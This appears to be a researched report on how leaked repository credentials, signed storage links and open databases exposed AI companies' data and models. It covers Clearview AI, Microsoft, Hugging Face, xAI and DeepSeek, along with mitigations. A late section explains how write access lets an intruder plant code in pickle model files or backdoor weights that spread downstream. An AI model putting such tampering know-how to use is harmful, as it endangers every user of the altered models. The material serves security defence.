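# Misconfigured code repositories and leaked cloud credentials as a route to AI companies' data and models

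## How a key in a code repository opens a company's data

AI companies keep their code in repositories, which store every earlier version of each file, and rent cloud storage for their training data, finished models and logs of customers' conversations. To reach that storage, the companies' programs need a secret, which is a string such as a password, API key or access token that proves to a service who is making a request. Developers often leave the secret in the code. An outsider who can read the code can then use the secret to get the same access as the company's own program, without having to exploit a software flaw.

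The problem is older than the current AI industry. *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI*, a post by the cloud-security company Wiz, lists incidents at Uber in 2016 and Scotiabank in 2019. The standard example among AI companies is Clearview AI, a facial-recognition firm whose misconfigured repository exposed its code and storage keys in 2020.

The route from code to data has five steps. A secret becomes readable to outsiders (exposure). A person or a program finds it (discovery), checks that it still works (test) and uses it (access). The files opened this way may hold more secrets, which open other systems (spread).

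### Why a deleted secret stays readable

Most developers manage code with Git, a program that records a project as a series of commits. Each commit is a snapshot of all the files, with an identifier computed from its contents and a pointer to the snapshot before it. If a developer commits a file with a password in it, then deletes the file or overwrites the line in a new commit, the previous snapshot still contains the password. Anyone who can open the repository can go back to that snapshot and read it.

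Developers who know this sometimes rewrite the history instead. They reset the project to the commit before the mistake and force the code host to accept the change. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (2025) found that developers repeatedly do this in public repositories to remove private keys. The bad commit then disappears from the ordinary view, but it usually still exists. GitHub, the largest code host, says in *Removing sensitive data from a repository* that the commit may remain in other people's downloaded copies (clones), in cached pages on the site, and in any pull request (proposed change) that refers to it.

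The key may also remain in forks, which are copies of the repository under other accounts, with their own settings. GitHub's *Forks* explains that a repository and its forks share Git data, so a commit pushed to one can be accessible from the others, even after the owner deletes the fork it came from. If a company makes a public repository private, the existing public forks stay public.

Leon, in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, describes a 2024 case in which a major technology company accidentally published a private key for an employee's GitHub account, which gave wide access to the company's code. Leon reported it, and the company immediately deleted the whole repository. The key could still be read through a fork, even though that fork had never included the commit containing the key. Leon, who works for a maker of secret scanners (programs that search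 files for strings that look like secrets), also examined three much-copied repositories of a large AI company and found 40 valid API keys in deleted forks. Those keys probably belonged to people who had made the forks and pasted their own keys into example files, so the figure is weak evidence about the AI company's own habits, but it does show that many people think deletion fixes a leak. Brizinov, in *How I Scanned all of GitHub's "Oops Commits" for Leaked Secrets*, ran a far larger search and found thousands of working secrets in commits that developers had tried to erase since 2020.

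GitHub's instructions describe how a site administrator can purge a commit once no branch, tag, pull request or fork refers to it, so Leon's claim that such data stays accessible forever is slightly too strong. But purging requires the cooperation of every fork's owner, and it doesn't remove the commit from clones. A colleague with an old clone can bring the secret back with one routine upload. GitHub also points out that anyone else with an old clone can see where its history diverges from the repository's, and so find the secret.

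Revoking a leaked secret makes the issuing service stop accepting it, so any copies left in forks of the repository no longer work. GitHub recommends doing this first, after which rewriting the repository's history may be unnecessary. In *How to Fix a Leaked API Key*, Patel (2026) also advises beginners to invalidate the key first, then investigate its use, and only then remove it from the code.

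Revoking a leaked key stops every program that still uses it. Companies usually respond by rotating the key, which means issuing a new secret, moving their programs to it and revoking the old one. Patel advises creating the replacement first where possible, to shorten the interruption, though the leaked key keeps working in the meantime. Service providers face the same choice. GitHub automatically alerts many of them when one of their keys appears in public code, but Wiz observes that most do not revoke the key themselves, for fear of disrupting the customer. As a result, leaked keys stay valid for a long time. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), from another maker of scanners, reports that more than 64% of secrets the company had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026.

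### What a key opens, and for how long

An API key is a string that lets one program use another company's service, such as a map, a database or an AI model. An access token does much the same, and services typically issue it to a particular user or program with specific rights. Anyone who copies either one out of a file can normally use it, because the service cannot distinguish that person from the owner.

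Cloud companies keep files in named containers called storage buckets, which users can access through permission settings or with a key. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, a request for a protected file must include credentials that allow it, or AWS refuses the request. If the owner has shared the bucket publicly, the request needs no credentials.

Signed storage links are easier to overlook because they look like ordinary web addresses. Microsoft calls its version a shared access signature. Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* explains that the address itself contains the permissions (such as read, write or delete), the period for which they are valid, and proof that an authorised party issued them. Anyone who has the address can use those permissions during that period. This makes it convenient to share a dataset with an outside collaborator, but a developer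 can also paste the link into a public instruction page without realising it should be kept secret.

The link is also hard to cancel. According to Microsoft's *Manage access with stored access policies*, a company can revoke a link it has issued only by rotating the key of the whole storage account, which breaks every application that uses that key. To avoid this, the company can tie the link in advance to a policy on the server, which it can later change or withdraw. Microsoft does not offer such policies for account-level signatures, which can give access to several storage services at once.

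The harm a leaked secret can do depends mostly on its scope, meaning the resources and actions it allows, and its lifetime. On AWS, customers write policies that set which actions a user may take, on which resources and under what conditions. The exception is the account's original "root" user, whose credentials allow everything. Ordinary AWS access keys never expire, while temporary ones last from a few minutes to several hours. A temporary credential that a system issues for one job has often expired before anyone finds it. Two keys in a notebook can look much alike even if one can read a single folder until the evening and the other still gives full access to the account three years later. AWS says on its security blog that exposed long-term credentials are the top entry point in the incidents its customer response team sees. Few organisations are better placed to know, but the claim covers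 only the cases that reach that team, and AWS gives no count.

A key's scope also determines whether an intruder can only read data or can change it too. Read access lets someone copy training data, customer records or model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The owner may notice nothing, and fixing the leak later doesn't recover the copies. With write access, the intruder can alter training data, replace a model with a doctored one, or publish a false release that customers then install. One of the tokens Brizinov found had administrator rights over every repository of Istio, a widely used open-source program for managing traffic between the parts of large applications. According to Brizinov, its holder could have pushed code, created releases or deleted the project. The Istio team revoked it quickly. After an intrusion with read access, an AI company has to find out what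 was copied. If the intruder had write access, it has to determine whether the models built since then can still be trusted.

Some keys give access to little data but still let a thief run models on a commercial AI service at the owner's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking.

### Three different faults

News reports tend to call all of these incidents "leaks", but the faults differ and so do the repairs.

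A misconfigured setting can let outsiders into a repository that a company meant to keep private, as happened at Clearview AI. Correcting the setting prevents further access, but the company still has to revoke every secret in the repository, including those in old versions, because it seldom knows what visitors copied.

A secret can also leak through a repository that is public on purpose. AI companies publish a good deal of code, such as demonstrations, libraries and test suites, and a secret can slip in even when every access setting is correct. The secret is often outside the company's own repositories. In a month-long scan, Wiz found that 56% of the secrets that could affect a company were in employees' personal repositories. Wiz says the scan was not systematic, so the exact share means little, but a company that watches only its official account would have missed all of those secrets.

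In the remaining case, anyone can access the storage without a key. In January 2025 researchers at Wiz found, within minutes of starting to look, a database of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that accepted commands from the internet without a login. Fortune (2025) reported that it held chat histories and internal data and allowed full control over database operations, so a visitor could have changed the data as well as read it. No secret scanner would have caught this exposure, and rotating keys would not have closed it. The database also contained API secrets, which a visitor could have copied.

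### Where machine learning work multiplies secrets

Training a model involves moving large amounts of data between different companies' services, and nearly every transfer needs a credential. A dataset loader, the code that fetches training examples, needs a key or a signed link to the storage bucket. The training job runs on rented machines, reads from that bucket and writes the finished model elsewhere. The build pipeline, the automated system that tests code and publishes releases, has its own secrets and may write them into files that nobody reads. *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (2025), a study of open-source Android projects, found cloud credentials disproportionately in automatically generated files. These were scanner matches, and Android apps are not training code, but machine learning projects also generate such files.

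Wiz found notebooks to be by far the most leak-prone type of file. Researchers use notebooks to write code, run it piece by piece and see the output underneath, and the file stores the output along with the code. In one of Wiz's examples, the developer had correctly loaded the key from a setting outside the code, but the next line printed the configuration as a check. This saved the key in the notebook's output, where a reviewer who read only the code would have missed it.

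The most common secrets in those notebooks were keys for Hugging Face, Microsoft's hosted OpenAI models and Weights & Biases, an experiment tracker that records the settings and results of each training run. Wiz's *Exposure Report*, a later scan of leading private AI companies, describes one company whose employees had leaked several Weights & Biases keys, which exposed the training data of many private models. At the same company, a single Hugging Face token in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 private models.

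Hugging Face is the largest model hub, a site where people share models, datasets and small applications. The applications often need secrets, which the hubs recommend that developers enter in a settings page instead of the code. This advice is sound, but applications that follow it can still leak secrets. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examined 972,546 public applications on three hubs and flagged 936 that had followed the official guidance but potentially leaked credentials, because the running application wrote them to a log that anyone could read. Manual checks of a sample confirmed many real leaks. The logs also contained prompts that users had typed. Training applications on these hubs carry an additional risk because they have write access by design, which they use to save the new model to the user's account with credentials that the hub manages.

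The hub itself stores many companies' secrets. In June 2024 Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to the secrets of its hosted applications and advised users to rotate them. Gu and colleagues write that the incident compromised the secrets of multiple users. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) gives a narrower and safer interpretation, that the disclosure shows the platform treated the credentials as potentially exposed, not that anyone took or used them all.

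Configuration files for AI coding tools are another place where keys can leak. Many programmers now connect an AI assistant to outside services through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Wiz found that the setup instructions for several popular connectors tell users to write their keys directly into a configuration file. ElevenLabs, a synthetic voice company, leaked a key to its own service in such a file and fixed the leak promptly after Wiz reported it.

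Some of an AI company's data is held by contractors it pays to write and label training examples, and one contractor may serve several competitors. Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach, Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The attackers came in through LiteLLM, a software component that Mercor used, so this was not a simple case of a key in a repository. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the breach may have exposed how several AI companies select and label their data, which a rival would find harder to reproduce than a dataset.

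Inference logs, the records of users' prompts and a model's responses, are the most personal of these data stores. Engineers keep them to find faults and tend to store them in systems built for convenience, as DeepSeek's publicly accessible database suggests.

### One invented key, from notebook to model

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a speech-recognition start-up wants to know why a dataset loader is slow. She forks the company's public demonstration code under her own account, writes a notebook, loads the cloud key used by the nightly training job and prints the configuration. The key never expires, and it can read and write every storage bucket the company has. She uploads the notebook with its output.

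This step exposed the key, and it was the easiest point at which to prevent the steps that followed. A rule that strips the output from notebooks before each commit would have removed the key. Push protection, with which the code host blocks uploads containing secrets it recognises, might have blocked the upload. If the training job had used a short-lived credential, the published key would have stopped working by the next morning. A scanner that covered only the company's own repositories would not have helped, because the fork was in the engineer's account.

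The next morning she sees the mistake and deletes the fork. She tells nobody, since the page is gone. But the commit is still readable through the original repository. Revoking the key in the cloud console would have taken five minutes and stopped anyone who found it from using it.

AWS warns that attackers use automated tools to harvest credentials from public repositories, and GitHub, which sells protection against leaks, asserts that attackers typically exploit exposed secrets within seconds. Cloud providers and code hosts also search public code and send warnings, but in this company the warning goes to the address of a founder who left in the spring.

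The harvesting program then tests the key against the cloud service and finds that it is live, meaning the service still accepts it. Rotating keys every 90 days, which AWS recommends as a minimum, would have helped only if a rotation had fallen between the key's exposure and this test. A rule rejecting any use of the key from outside the company's network would have blocked the test and everything after it, even with the key still valid. The company could also have left a canary credential in the repository, a decoy that gives no access but triggers an alert when someone tries it. The canary would not have blocked the attacker, but the company would have learned that a stranger was trying its keys.

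The intruder lists the buckets and copies 40,000 hours of customers' recordings and the weights of the current model. The training job only needed to read one bucket and write to one other. A key limited to those permissions would have exposed the training recordings, but not the model's weights or the customers' files. Because this key also allows writing, the intruder could change the transcripts used in tomorrow night's training run without triggering an error message.

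One bucket holds an old backup of a server's settings, which includes a database password and a token for the company's account on a model hub. The password gives the intruder access to the logs of what customers dictated. The token allows publishing, so the intruder can replace the model that other companies download. If the company had kept its secrets in a secret manager, a service that stores them centrally and supplies them to programs as they run, the backup would have contained only their names. A read-only hub token would not have let the intruder publish anything.

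When somebody looks at the bill and revokes the training key, two other keys still work. Patel's rule is that investigators should assume someone may have read or changed anything within the key's permissions. For this company, that means every bucket, every secret in those buckets, and whatever those secrets open. AWS tells customers to keep its quarantine policy on the compromised key until they have finished all the repairs, and to check for unauthorized machines and permission changes. The company can deal with the engineer's notebook last.

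## The Clearview AI exposure of 2020

Clearview AI, a New York company, sells a search engine for faces, mainly to police forces. A customer uploads a photograph, and the software returns matching pictures from a collection of about three billion that the company copied from social media and other public websites. On 16 April 2020, Zack Whittaker reported in TechCrunch that Clearview had kept its source code on a server that anyone could enter. Mossab Hussein, chief security officer of the Dubai security firm SpiderSilk, had found the server and told the company.

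### A login page that admitted everyone

The repository had a password, but according to Biometric Update's *Server misconfiguration leaks source code for Clearview AI biometrics apps*, a misconfigured server let anyone register as a new user, log in, and read the code and the secrets stored with it.

Code-hosting software offers open self-registration so that volunteers can create their own accounts on public projects. On a company's private server, administrators tend to assume that every account belongs to a colleague, and may let every account read most of the code. Either setting can be harmless alone, but when a server combines them, any visitor can create an account and read most of the code, even though the server requires a password.

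The login page probably made the fault harder to notice. An employee who opened the address would have seen a password prompt and assumed the code was private. An automated check for servers that answer without a login would have caught DeepSeek's open database, but it would have passed this server. Stricter password rules would not have helped, because an intruder could register a new account instead of breaking into an existing one. The simplest way for a company to check its own server is to try to register as an outsider.

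Clearview's mistake was to let strangers register as users. *Breach of Clearview AI Server Exposed Source Code, Secret Keys and More* (Baker, 2020) quotes an executive at another security firm as saying that the setting let attackers "bypass authentication methods". This is misleading, because the server correctly recognised each visitor as a registered user.

Clearview vetted police officers who wanted to search for a face far more carefully than strangers who wanted its source code. Its lawyer told the science committee of the US House of Representatives on 17 March 2020 that a trained employee had to approve every application for a customer account, after checking the applicant's email domain and employer (Ekeland, 2020). Strangers could get the source code without this check.

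On 24 March Ekeland told Senator Edward Markey that Clearview had audited "all web routes" for permission problems. TechCrunch reported the exposure about three weeks later. Biometric Update says only that the exposure lasted for a limited time, so the audit may have missed the code server or someone may have changed the setting afterwards.

### From the code to the videos

The repository held the source code for Clearview's apps and keys to its cloud storage buckets. The buckets contained finished copies of the apps and unreleased versions for testing. ITPro's *Clearview AI source code exposed in major security lapse* lists finished apps for Windows, Mac, Android and iOS. The repository also held access tokens for Slack, a workplace messaging service. According to Engadget's *Server screw-up exposes Clearview’s facial recognition AI software*, anyone with those tokens could have read the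 company's internal messages without a password.

One bucket held about 70,000 videos recorded in the lobby of a Manhattan residential building by Insight, a prototype security camera that Clearview later discontinued. Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's founder and chief executive, said the company had collected the footage "strictly for debugging purposes" and with the permission of the building's management, but he did not claim that the residents had agreed.

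The videos were in cloud storage, not in the repository. Someone who read only the code would have learned how Clearview's apps worked, but anyone who also used the storage keys could watch videos of people entering and leaving their homes. Keys limited to the app files would not have given access to the videos.

None of the press accounts report whether the keys also gave write access. If they did, an intruder could have planted a doctored app for police forces to install.

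SC Media's *Clearview AI source code, facial recognition apps, data exposed* describes the fault as a storage bucket left open, but in Hussein's account the credentials for the buckets were readable in the repository. Clearview therefore had to replace them, and Ton-That said the company had changed the exposed keys. It also had to close registration, because otherwise the next visitor could have read any new keys stored in the same place.

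### Whether the exposure included personal information

Ton-That told TechCrunch that the flaw "did not expose any personally identifiable information, search history or biometric identifiers." Nothing in the published accounts contradicts him on search history, and he may be right about biometric identifiers in a narrow sense. Clearview's software converts each face into a vector of 512 numbers and finds matches by comparing vectors. Raw video shows faces but contains no vectors until someone runs it through such software.

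The claim about personally identifiable information is much harder to accept. The videos showed people in the building where they lived, and Clearview's whole business depends on a picture of a face often being enough to identify someone.

Clearview's lawyer, Ekeland, used an unusually narrow definition of personally identifying information. On 12 June 2020 he told the House committee that the company did not collect what federal law calls by that name. He dismissed a government memorandum that the committee had cited for its definition because it was not law, and gave names, addresses and social security numbers as examples of what the company did not intentionally collect. Ekeland was defending the copying of photographs from the web, not the lobby videos, but a definition that excludes photographs of faces would presumably exclude videos of them too.

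Canada's privacy regulators disagreed with Clearview about the photographs, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021) treats as personal information. The report also calls facial biometric data particularly sensitive. Ton-That's statement was wrong about the videos, in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### The extortion charge and the refused bounty

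Ton-That also accused SpiderSilk of extortion. TechCrunch reported that the emails between the two companies did not support this. Hussein's account that he turned down a payment also makes the accusation less plausible. SpiderSilk did stand to gain from the publicity, as security firms usually do when they announce a discovery, but that is different from demanding money.

The payment was a bug bounty, a reward for outsiders who report security flaws. Clearview ran its bounty programme through HackerOne, a firm that specialises in such programmes, and Ton-That complained that SpiderSilk was not part of it. Hussein said he refused the money because accepting it would have stopped him from making the flaw public. Inverse's *Clearview AI somehow gets even sketchier, exposes its source code* likewise reports that the bounty would probably have barred SpiderSilk from discussing the flaws.

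A temporary ban on disclosure is reasonable because a company needs time to fix a vulnerability before attackers can read about it. Once the company has fixed it and changed the keys, silence mostly protects its reputation. If Hussein had accepted, the people filmed in the lobby would probably never have learned that strangers could watch the videos.

In his June letter, Ekeland cited the bounty programme as evidence of Clearview's commitment to security. He also mentioned an assessment by NCC Group, a security consultancy, and said the company was still addressing the weaknesses NCC Group had found. This was an improvement on March, when he had told the committee that outside assessments were only planned. The letter does not mention the exposed repository.

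### The face database and other possible visitors

TechCrunch did not report that Hussein, or anyone else, had reached the database of about three billion face images. According to Ekeland's June letter, which gives the company's own account, Clearview stored the photographs and the vectors separately, and only three employees had access to the image database. Limiting employee access gives little protection if a readable file contains a program's key to the same database, though nobody has reported finding such a key. Markey (2023), in a letter otherwise severely critical of the company, wrote that the database had not been hacked, "as far as the public knows".

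There is also no evidence that anyone besides Hussein entered the code server. Ton-That said Clearview had carried out "a full forensic audit of the host" and confirmed that there had been no other unauthorised access. That is plausible, since a stranger had to create an account and the server would normally have recorded it. But "the host" suggests that the audit covered only the code server. If someone had copied a storage key or Slack token and used it later, the storage provider's or Slack's logs would show it. An audit of the code server could show whether anyone else had taken the keys, but Clearview would have needed the other logs to learn what anyone who took them had opened.

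### Two earlier incidents

Clearview had two other security incidents in early 2020, which some accounts confuse with this one. In February the company told customers that someone had gained unauthorised access to its customer list, including the number of accounts and searches (Biometric Update, *Controversial biometrics firm reports facial recognition client list breached*). Ekeland told Fortune (2020) that the company had patched the flaw and that its servers "were never accessed". No published account gives evidence that the thief used the code server.

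In the other incident, reporters at Gizmodo downloaded Clearview's Android app from a publicly accessible Amazon server, without needing a key from a repository. They found that the app would not search for faces without a login, which suggests that a copy of an app from the April exposure would not have been enough to search the database.

Baker's article conflates the February and April incidents, first saying that "the breach was reported in February" and then describing the code server as a later discovery. The House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson and Chairman Foster Seek Further Information on Clearview AI* (2020) makes the same mistake, stating that the February hack had exposed essentially all the source code of Clearview's tool for collecting photographs. It argues that anyone with the code could run their own searches and gather social media users' biometric data.

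This argument is partly right. The code might help someone build a similar tool, but that person would still have to collect billions of photographs, because source code does not contain the database. The committee had asked about the exposure but attributed it to the wrong incident. Ekeland's reply in June did not correct the mistake or mention the source code, and the committee received no explanation of how the exposure had happened.

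### No official finding on security

The House committee, the Canadian regulators and the Vermont courts all dealt with Clearview, but none made a finding on whether its security was adequate. The closest to a finding was an accusation by the Vermont Attorney General's Office (2020). On 5 March 2020, before the TechCrunch report, the office told Clearview that it had failed to provide adequate data security, citing the February theft as evidence.

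After the report, officials mostly pursued other questions. A letter from Markey (2020), dated 30 April, is about using facial recognition to track coronavirus patients and does not mention the code server. Later that year, the House Science Committee's *Chairs Johnson and Foster Issue Statement on Clearview AI’s New Contract* criticised the company's methods for ensuring accuracy.

Canadian investigators examined whether Clearview had people's consent and an appropriate purpose for collecting their images, and mentioned data breaches as one of the risks to those people. Clearview told the investigators that even a stolen copy of the whole database would not be sensitive, because the photographs were already online and the vectors were useless outside its own app. That argument would not apply to the lobby videos, which the company had recorded itself.

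Vermont sued Clearview, but a judge dismissed the case because the state had filed it in the wrong county. The Vermont Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Clark Refiles Lawsuit Against Clearview AI* (2025) announced a second suit, which alleged, among other things, that Clearview exposed residents' sensitive data to potential theft. In Vermont Superior Court's *State of Vermont v. Clearview AI, Inc* (2025), the judge dismissed this suit too, because Clearview did no substantial business in the state and the court therefore had no jurisdiction over it. He did not rule on the company's security. The attorney general told VTDigger that her office was considering its options.

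### What one case can establish

The Clearview case is good evidence that an outsider can use a misconfigured registration setting to reach a company's code, find storage keys there, and use them to access private recordings. The evidence is stronger than many security firms' reports because the company confirmed much of it. Ton-That acknowledged the flaw, explained the videos and said Clearview had changed the keys. Clearview and SpiderSilk disagreed mainly about how to describe the incident and about SpiderSilk's motives.

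A single case cannot show how common such exposures are, how long they usually last, or how often thieves find them before researchers do. It also cannot show that the problem is limited to one company or period. In August 2026, for instance, Ars Technica's *Reverse-lookup service exposed millions of photos of people’s faces* (2026) reported that a people-search service had left more than 9 million image files in open storage.

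Published cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because someone has to find the fault, be free to talk about it and interest a journalist. Clearview was already notorious in April 2020, which probably made its mistake more newsworthy than the same mistake at an unknown start-up. Cases in which the finder accepted a bounty and agreed to stay silent do not appear in the public record.

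## Exposures at AI companies found by outside researchers

Since the Clearview AI case, security researchers have published accounts of similar exposures at much larger companies. Four of these accounts, from 2023 to 2025, are detailed enough to compare. At Microsoft, on Hugging Face and at xAI, someone had put a working credential into public code, while at DeepSeek visitors did not need a credential.

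### Microsoft's download link

Microsoft's AI research division ran a public repository with code and models for image recognition. The repository included a signed storage link for downloading the models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but the link opened the entire storage account. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords for Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

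To make a link of this type, an employee fills in a form with the scope (one file, one container or the whole account), the permissions and an expiry date. The employee's browser then fetches the account key, which is the master secret for that storage account, and uses it to compute a signature. In simplified form:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(account key; scope, permissions, expiry date)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that combines a secret key with a text and returns a short code, which serves here as the signature. Nobody can compute the code without the key, and any change to the text changes the code. The browser adds the employee's choices and the signature to the storage address. When someone opens the link, Azure recomputes the signature with its own copy of the key. If the two signatures match and the link has not expired, Azure grants the access specified in the link.

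Azure can check a link this way without keeping a list of links. The employee's browser signs the link, so Azure has no record that it exists, and the storage account looks private to an administrator who inspects it. The administrator can learn of a link only when somebody uses it, and only if they have already turned on detailed logging for that account, which costs extra.

Microsoft's link gave full control of the account, so anyone who had it could read, overwrite or delete every file. The researchers first published a link on 20 July 2020, set to expire on 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021 they changed the expiry date to 6 October 2051. Someone must have made a new link to do this, because the signature covers the date and an existing link can't be extended. Presumably the download had stopped working the day before, and that person chose a distant date to keep it from happening again.

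Thirty years is well within Azure's limits. The security company Trend Micro notes that links signed with an account key can last up to 9,999 years, while links tied to a user's identity last at most seven days. Microsoft (2023) recommends an hour or less for all such links, which would have been too short for a download link in public instructions. A read-only link to a separate storage account containing only the public models would have been better here.

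Wiz reported the link to Microsoft on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft revoked it two days later. The link had given outsiders access for almost three years. A new link replaced it in the repository on 7 July, and both companies published accounts of the exposure in September.

The accounts agree on the cause and the dates, but Microsoft makes the exposure sound smaller. It describes the data as backups from two former employees and their messages to colleagues, and says no customer data was exposed and no other internal services were at risk. It does not give the amount of data or mention that the link gave write access. The passwords in the backups may have stopped working when the two employees left, which would support Microsoft's claim about other services, but Microsoft does not say that they did.

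Microsoft disclosed that its own scanner, which rechecks all the company's public repositories, had already found this link, but the result was wrongly marked as a false alarm. Microsoft does not explain how that happened, though a reviewer could easily have dismissed the link because it appeared in download instructions, where one would be expected. Microsoft says it has fixed the cause. It also extended the check it provides for GitHub, which had looked for links to sensitive files, to cover links that grant excessive permissions or stay valid too long.

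Neither company reports that anyone else used the link. But Wiz says Azure keeps only aggregated usage data by default, for up to 93 days. Unless Microsoft had turned on detailed logging, it probably could not have ruled out earlier visits.

Others at Microsoft made the researchers' mistake too. In the same year, Trend Micro found two signed links in the download addresses for PC Manager, a Microsoft maintenance program for Windows. Both allowed outsiders to overwrite the installers. Microsoft first made the links read-only and later stopped using them.

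### Hugging Face tokens in public code

In November 2023 Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security, a company that sells security for AI systems, searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face for access tokens to Hugging Face accounts. In *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, Lanyado (2023) reports finding 1,681 tokens that still worked. These gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Google and VMware. Of the working tokens, 655 had write access, and 77 of these allowed changes to an organisation's models or data.

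Lasso had full read and write access to the accounts behind three well-known families of open language models: Meta's Llama 2, BigScience's Bloom and EleutherAI's Pythia. To prove it, Lanyado created a model repository called "test" in Meta's account. Some tokens also allowed changes to 14 datasets, which users were downloading tens or hundreds of thousands of times a month.

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, found that any member of a Hugging Face organisation with write permission could change every model the organisation owned. A company could not limit a member to the one model that person worked on, so one employee's token with write permission could be used to change all of the company's models.

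The tokens also gave access to more than 10,000 private models. Lanyado says Lasso was able to "steal" these, putting the word in quotation marks, presumably to mean that it could have copied them. The post describes only one such download, of a private Microsoft model, for which Lasso used an older type of token that Hugging Face had declared obsolete. Hugging Face's software refused these tokens, but they still worked for reading after small changes to the software. Hugging Face fixed this after Lasso reported it.

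Many of the affected organisations, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and VMware, revoked their tokens on the day Lasso contacted them. Lanyado does not say how long the tokens had been public or whether anyone else had used them.

These numbers are from late 2023. According to Lanyado, Hugging Face was not actively protecting users whose tokens had leaked at the time. Lanyado urged the company to search continuously for leaked tokens and either revoke them or warn their owners, as GitHub already did with its own tokens.

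### What altering a shared model does to its users

An intruder with write access can hide a program in a model file. Many model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding the model along with its numbers. Loading the file runs these instructions, so an altered file can run the intruder's program on the user's machine and steal the data and keys stored there. Wiz found that the models in Microsoft's repository used this format, so an outsider with the link could have altered them to attack anyone who followed Microsoft's download instructions.

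Newer formats store only data, which prevents this attack, but pickle is still common. *PickleBall* (2025) found that 21% of popular models on Hugging Face were available only as pickle files, including more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The later study leaves out older repositories that people still download, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the danger has halved.

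The intruder can also change the model's weights, which a safer file format does not prevent. Jiang and colleagues describe earlier research on "BadNets", models that do well on standard tests but fail on inputs the attacker has chosen. In some cases the hidden behaviour survives further training on new data.

People who already have a clean copy of the model are safe until they download it again. But many programs fetch the current version of a model by name, so they could download an altered version without anyone deciding to update.

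An altered model can spread into other developers' code, applications and models. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. More than 5,000 public code repositories referred to at least one of them. One text classifier, with 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 repositories and 82 applications hosted on Hugging Face, and developers had trained 24 other models from it. The researchers found no sign, in the code patterns they analysed, that developers checked where a model came from. A flag doesn't necessarily mean that someone has tampered with a model, since the database also flags files for risky formats. But an altered version of Llama 2 could have spread in the same ways, and probably much further.

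Meta's reputation would have helped the intruder. Engineers told Jiang and colleagues that they commonly choose models from leading companies such as Google and Meta. Users can verify who made a change if it is cryptographically signed, but only 132 of the 63,182 model repositories that Jiang and colleagues collected in August 2022 had any signed changes.

Neither Wiz nor Lanyado reported finding a model that someone had altered.

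### Two xAI keys

On 2 March 2025, GitGuardian's scanner found an API key for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a settings file that an xAI employee had uploaded to a public repository. According to GitGuardian, its system automatically emailed the employee, and nobody at GitGuardian investigated further. The email was one of hundreds sent at about the same time, and only the employee's x.ai address made it unusual.

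The key still worked about two months later, when Philippe Caturegli, of the security consultancy Seralys, announced on LinkedIn that he had found it, tagging GitGuardian in the post. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that GitGuardian then discovered that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models. These included an unreleased version of the chatbot Grok and a model named "grok-spacex-2024-11-04".

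GitGuardian's Eric Fourrier told KrebsOnSecurity that xAI appeared to have tuned some of the models on data from SpaceX and others on data from Tesla, two of Musk's other companies. In its own post, GitGuardian says it can only speculate about the training data, though the model names make the guess plausible. Querying the models might have confirmed it but could also have revealed the companies' secrets, so GitGuardian did not query them and reported the key.

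The key let outsiders run the models and try to get them to repeat confidential training data, but neither account suggests that outsiders could have downloaded the weights. GitGuardian's marketing chief told KrebsOnSecurity that an attacker might also "tweak" a model or plant code in the supply chain, but nothing in the published description of the key supports this. Caturegli saw no indication that the key gave access to government or user data.

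GitGuardian spent hours looking for a security contact at xAI before reporting the key at 11 a.m. on 30 April. Twelve hours later, xAI asked it to resubmit the report through a bug bounty programme. GitGuardian didn't want a reward and regarded this as a needless delay. A few hours later, the repository disappeared and the key stopped working, so xAI probably revoked it early on 1 May. xAI did not update GitGuardian or answer KrebsOnSecurity's questions.

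The warning of 2 March went to the person who made the mistake and had no effect for 59 days, whereas the report to the company worked in less than a day, despite the detour. Companies that rely on such warnings should make sure their security team also receives them.

A second xAI key leaked on 13 July 2025, when an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) uploaded a script that contained it. The key gave access to at least 52 models, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), which does not say how many were private. The newest model was four days old. The repository disappeared soon after Caturegli emailed the employee, but the key still worked on 14 July.

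The July report also says that the first key came from a DOGE employee. KrebsOnSecurity's own May report described that person as a member of xAI's technical staff, and the x.ai email address supports that description.

### DeepSeek's open database

Wiz examined DeepSeek in January 2025 because the company's R1 model was in the news, and found an open database. Two of the roughly 30 public internet addresses it checked led to the database. One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January, with users' chats and API keys in plain text. Wiz's Nir Ohfeld said in Engadget's *Security researchers found a big hole in DeepSeek's security* that this exposure was "at the front door", whereas finding one like it normally takes hours of scanning.

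According to Wiz, a visitor could have controlled the database and, depending on the settings, might also have been able to read passwords and other files on the server. Wiz didn't try to read them, and says it did little more than list the database's contents.

The oldest entry dates from 6 January, but DeepSeek may have made the database public after that date, or before it if older entries were deleted.

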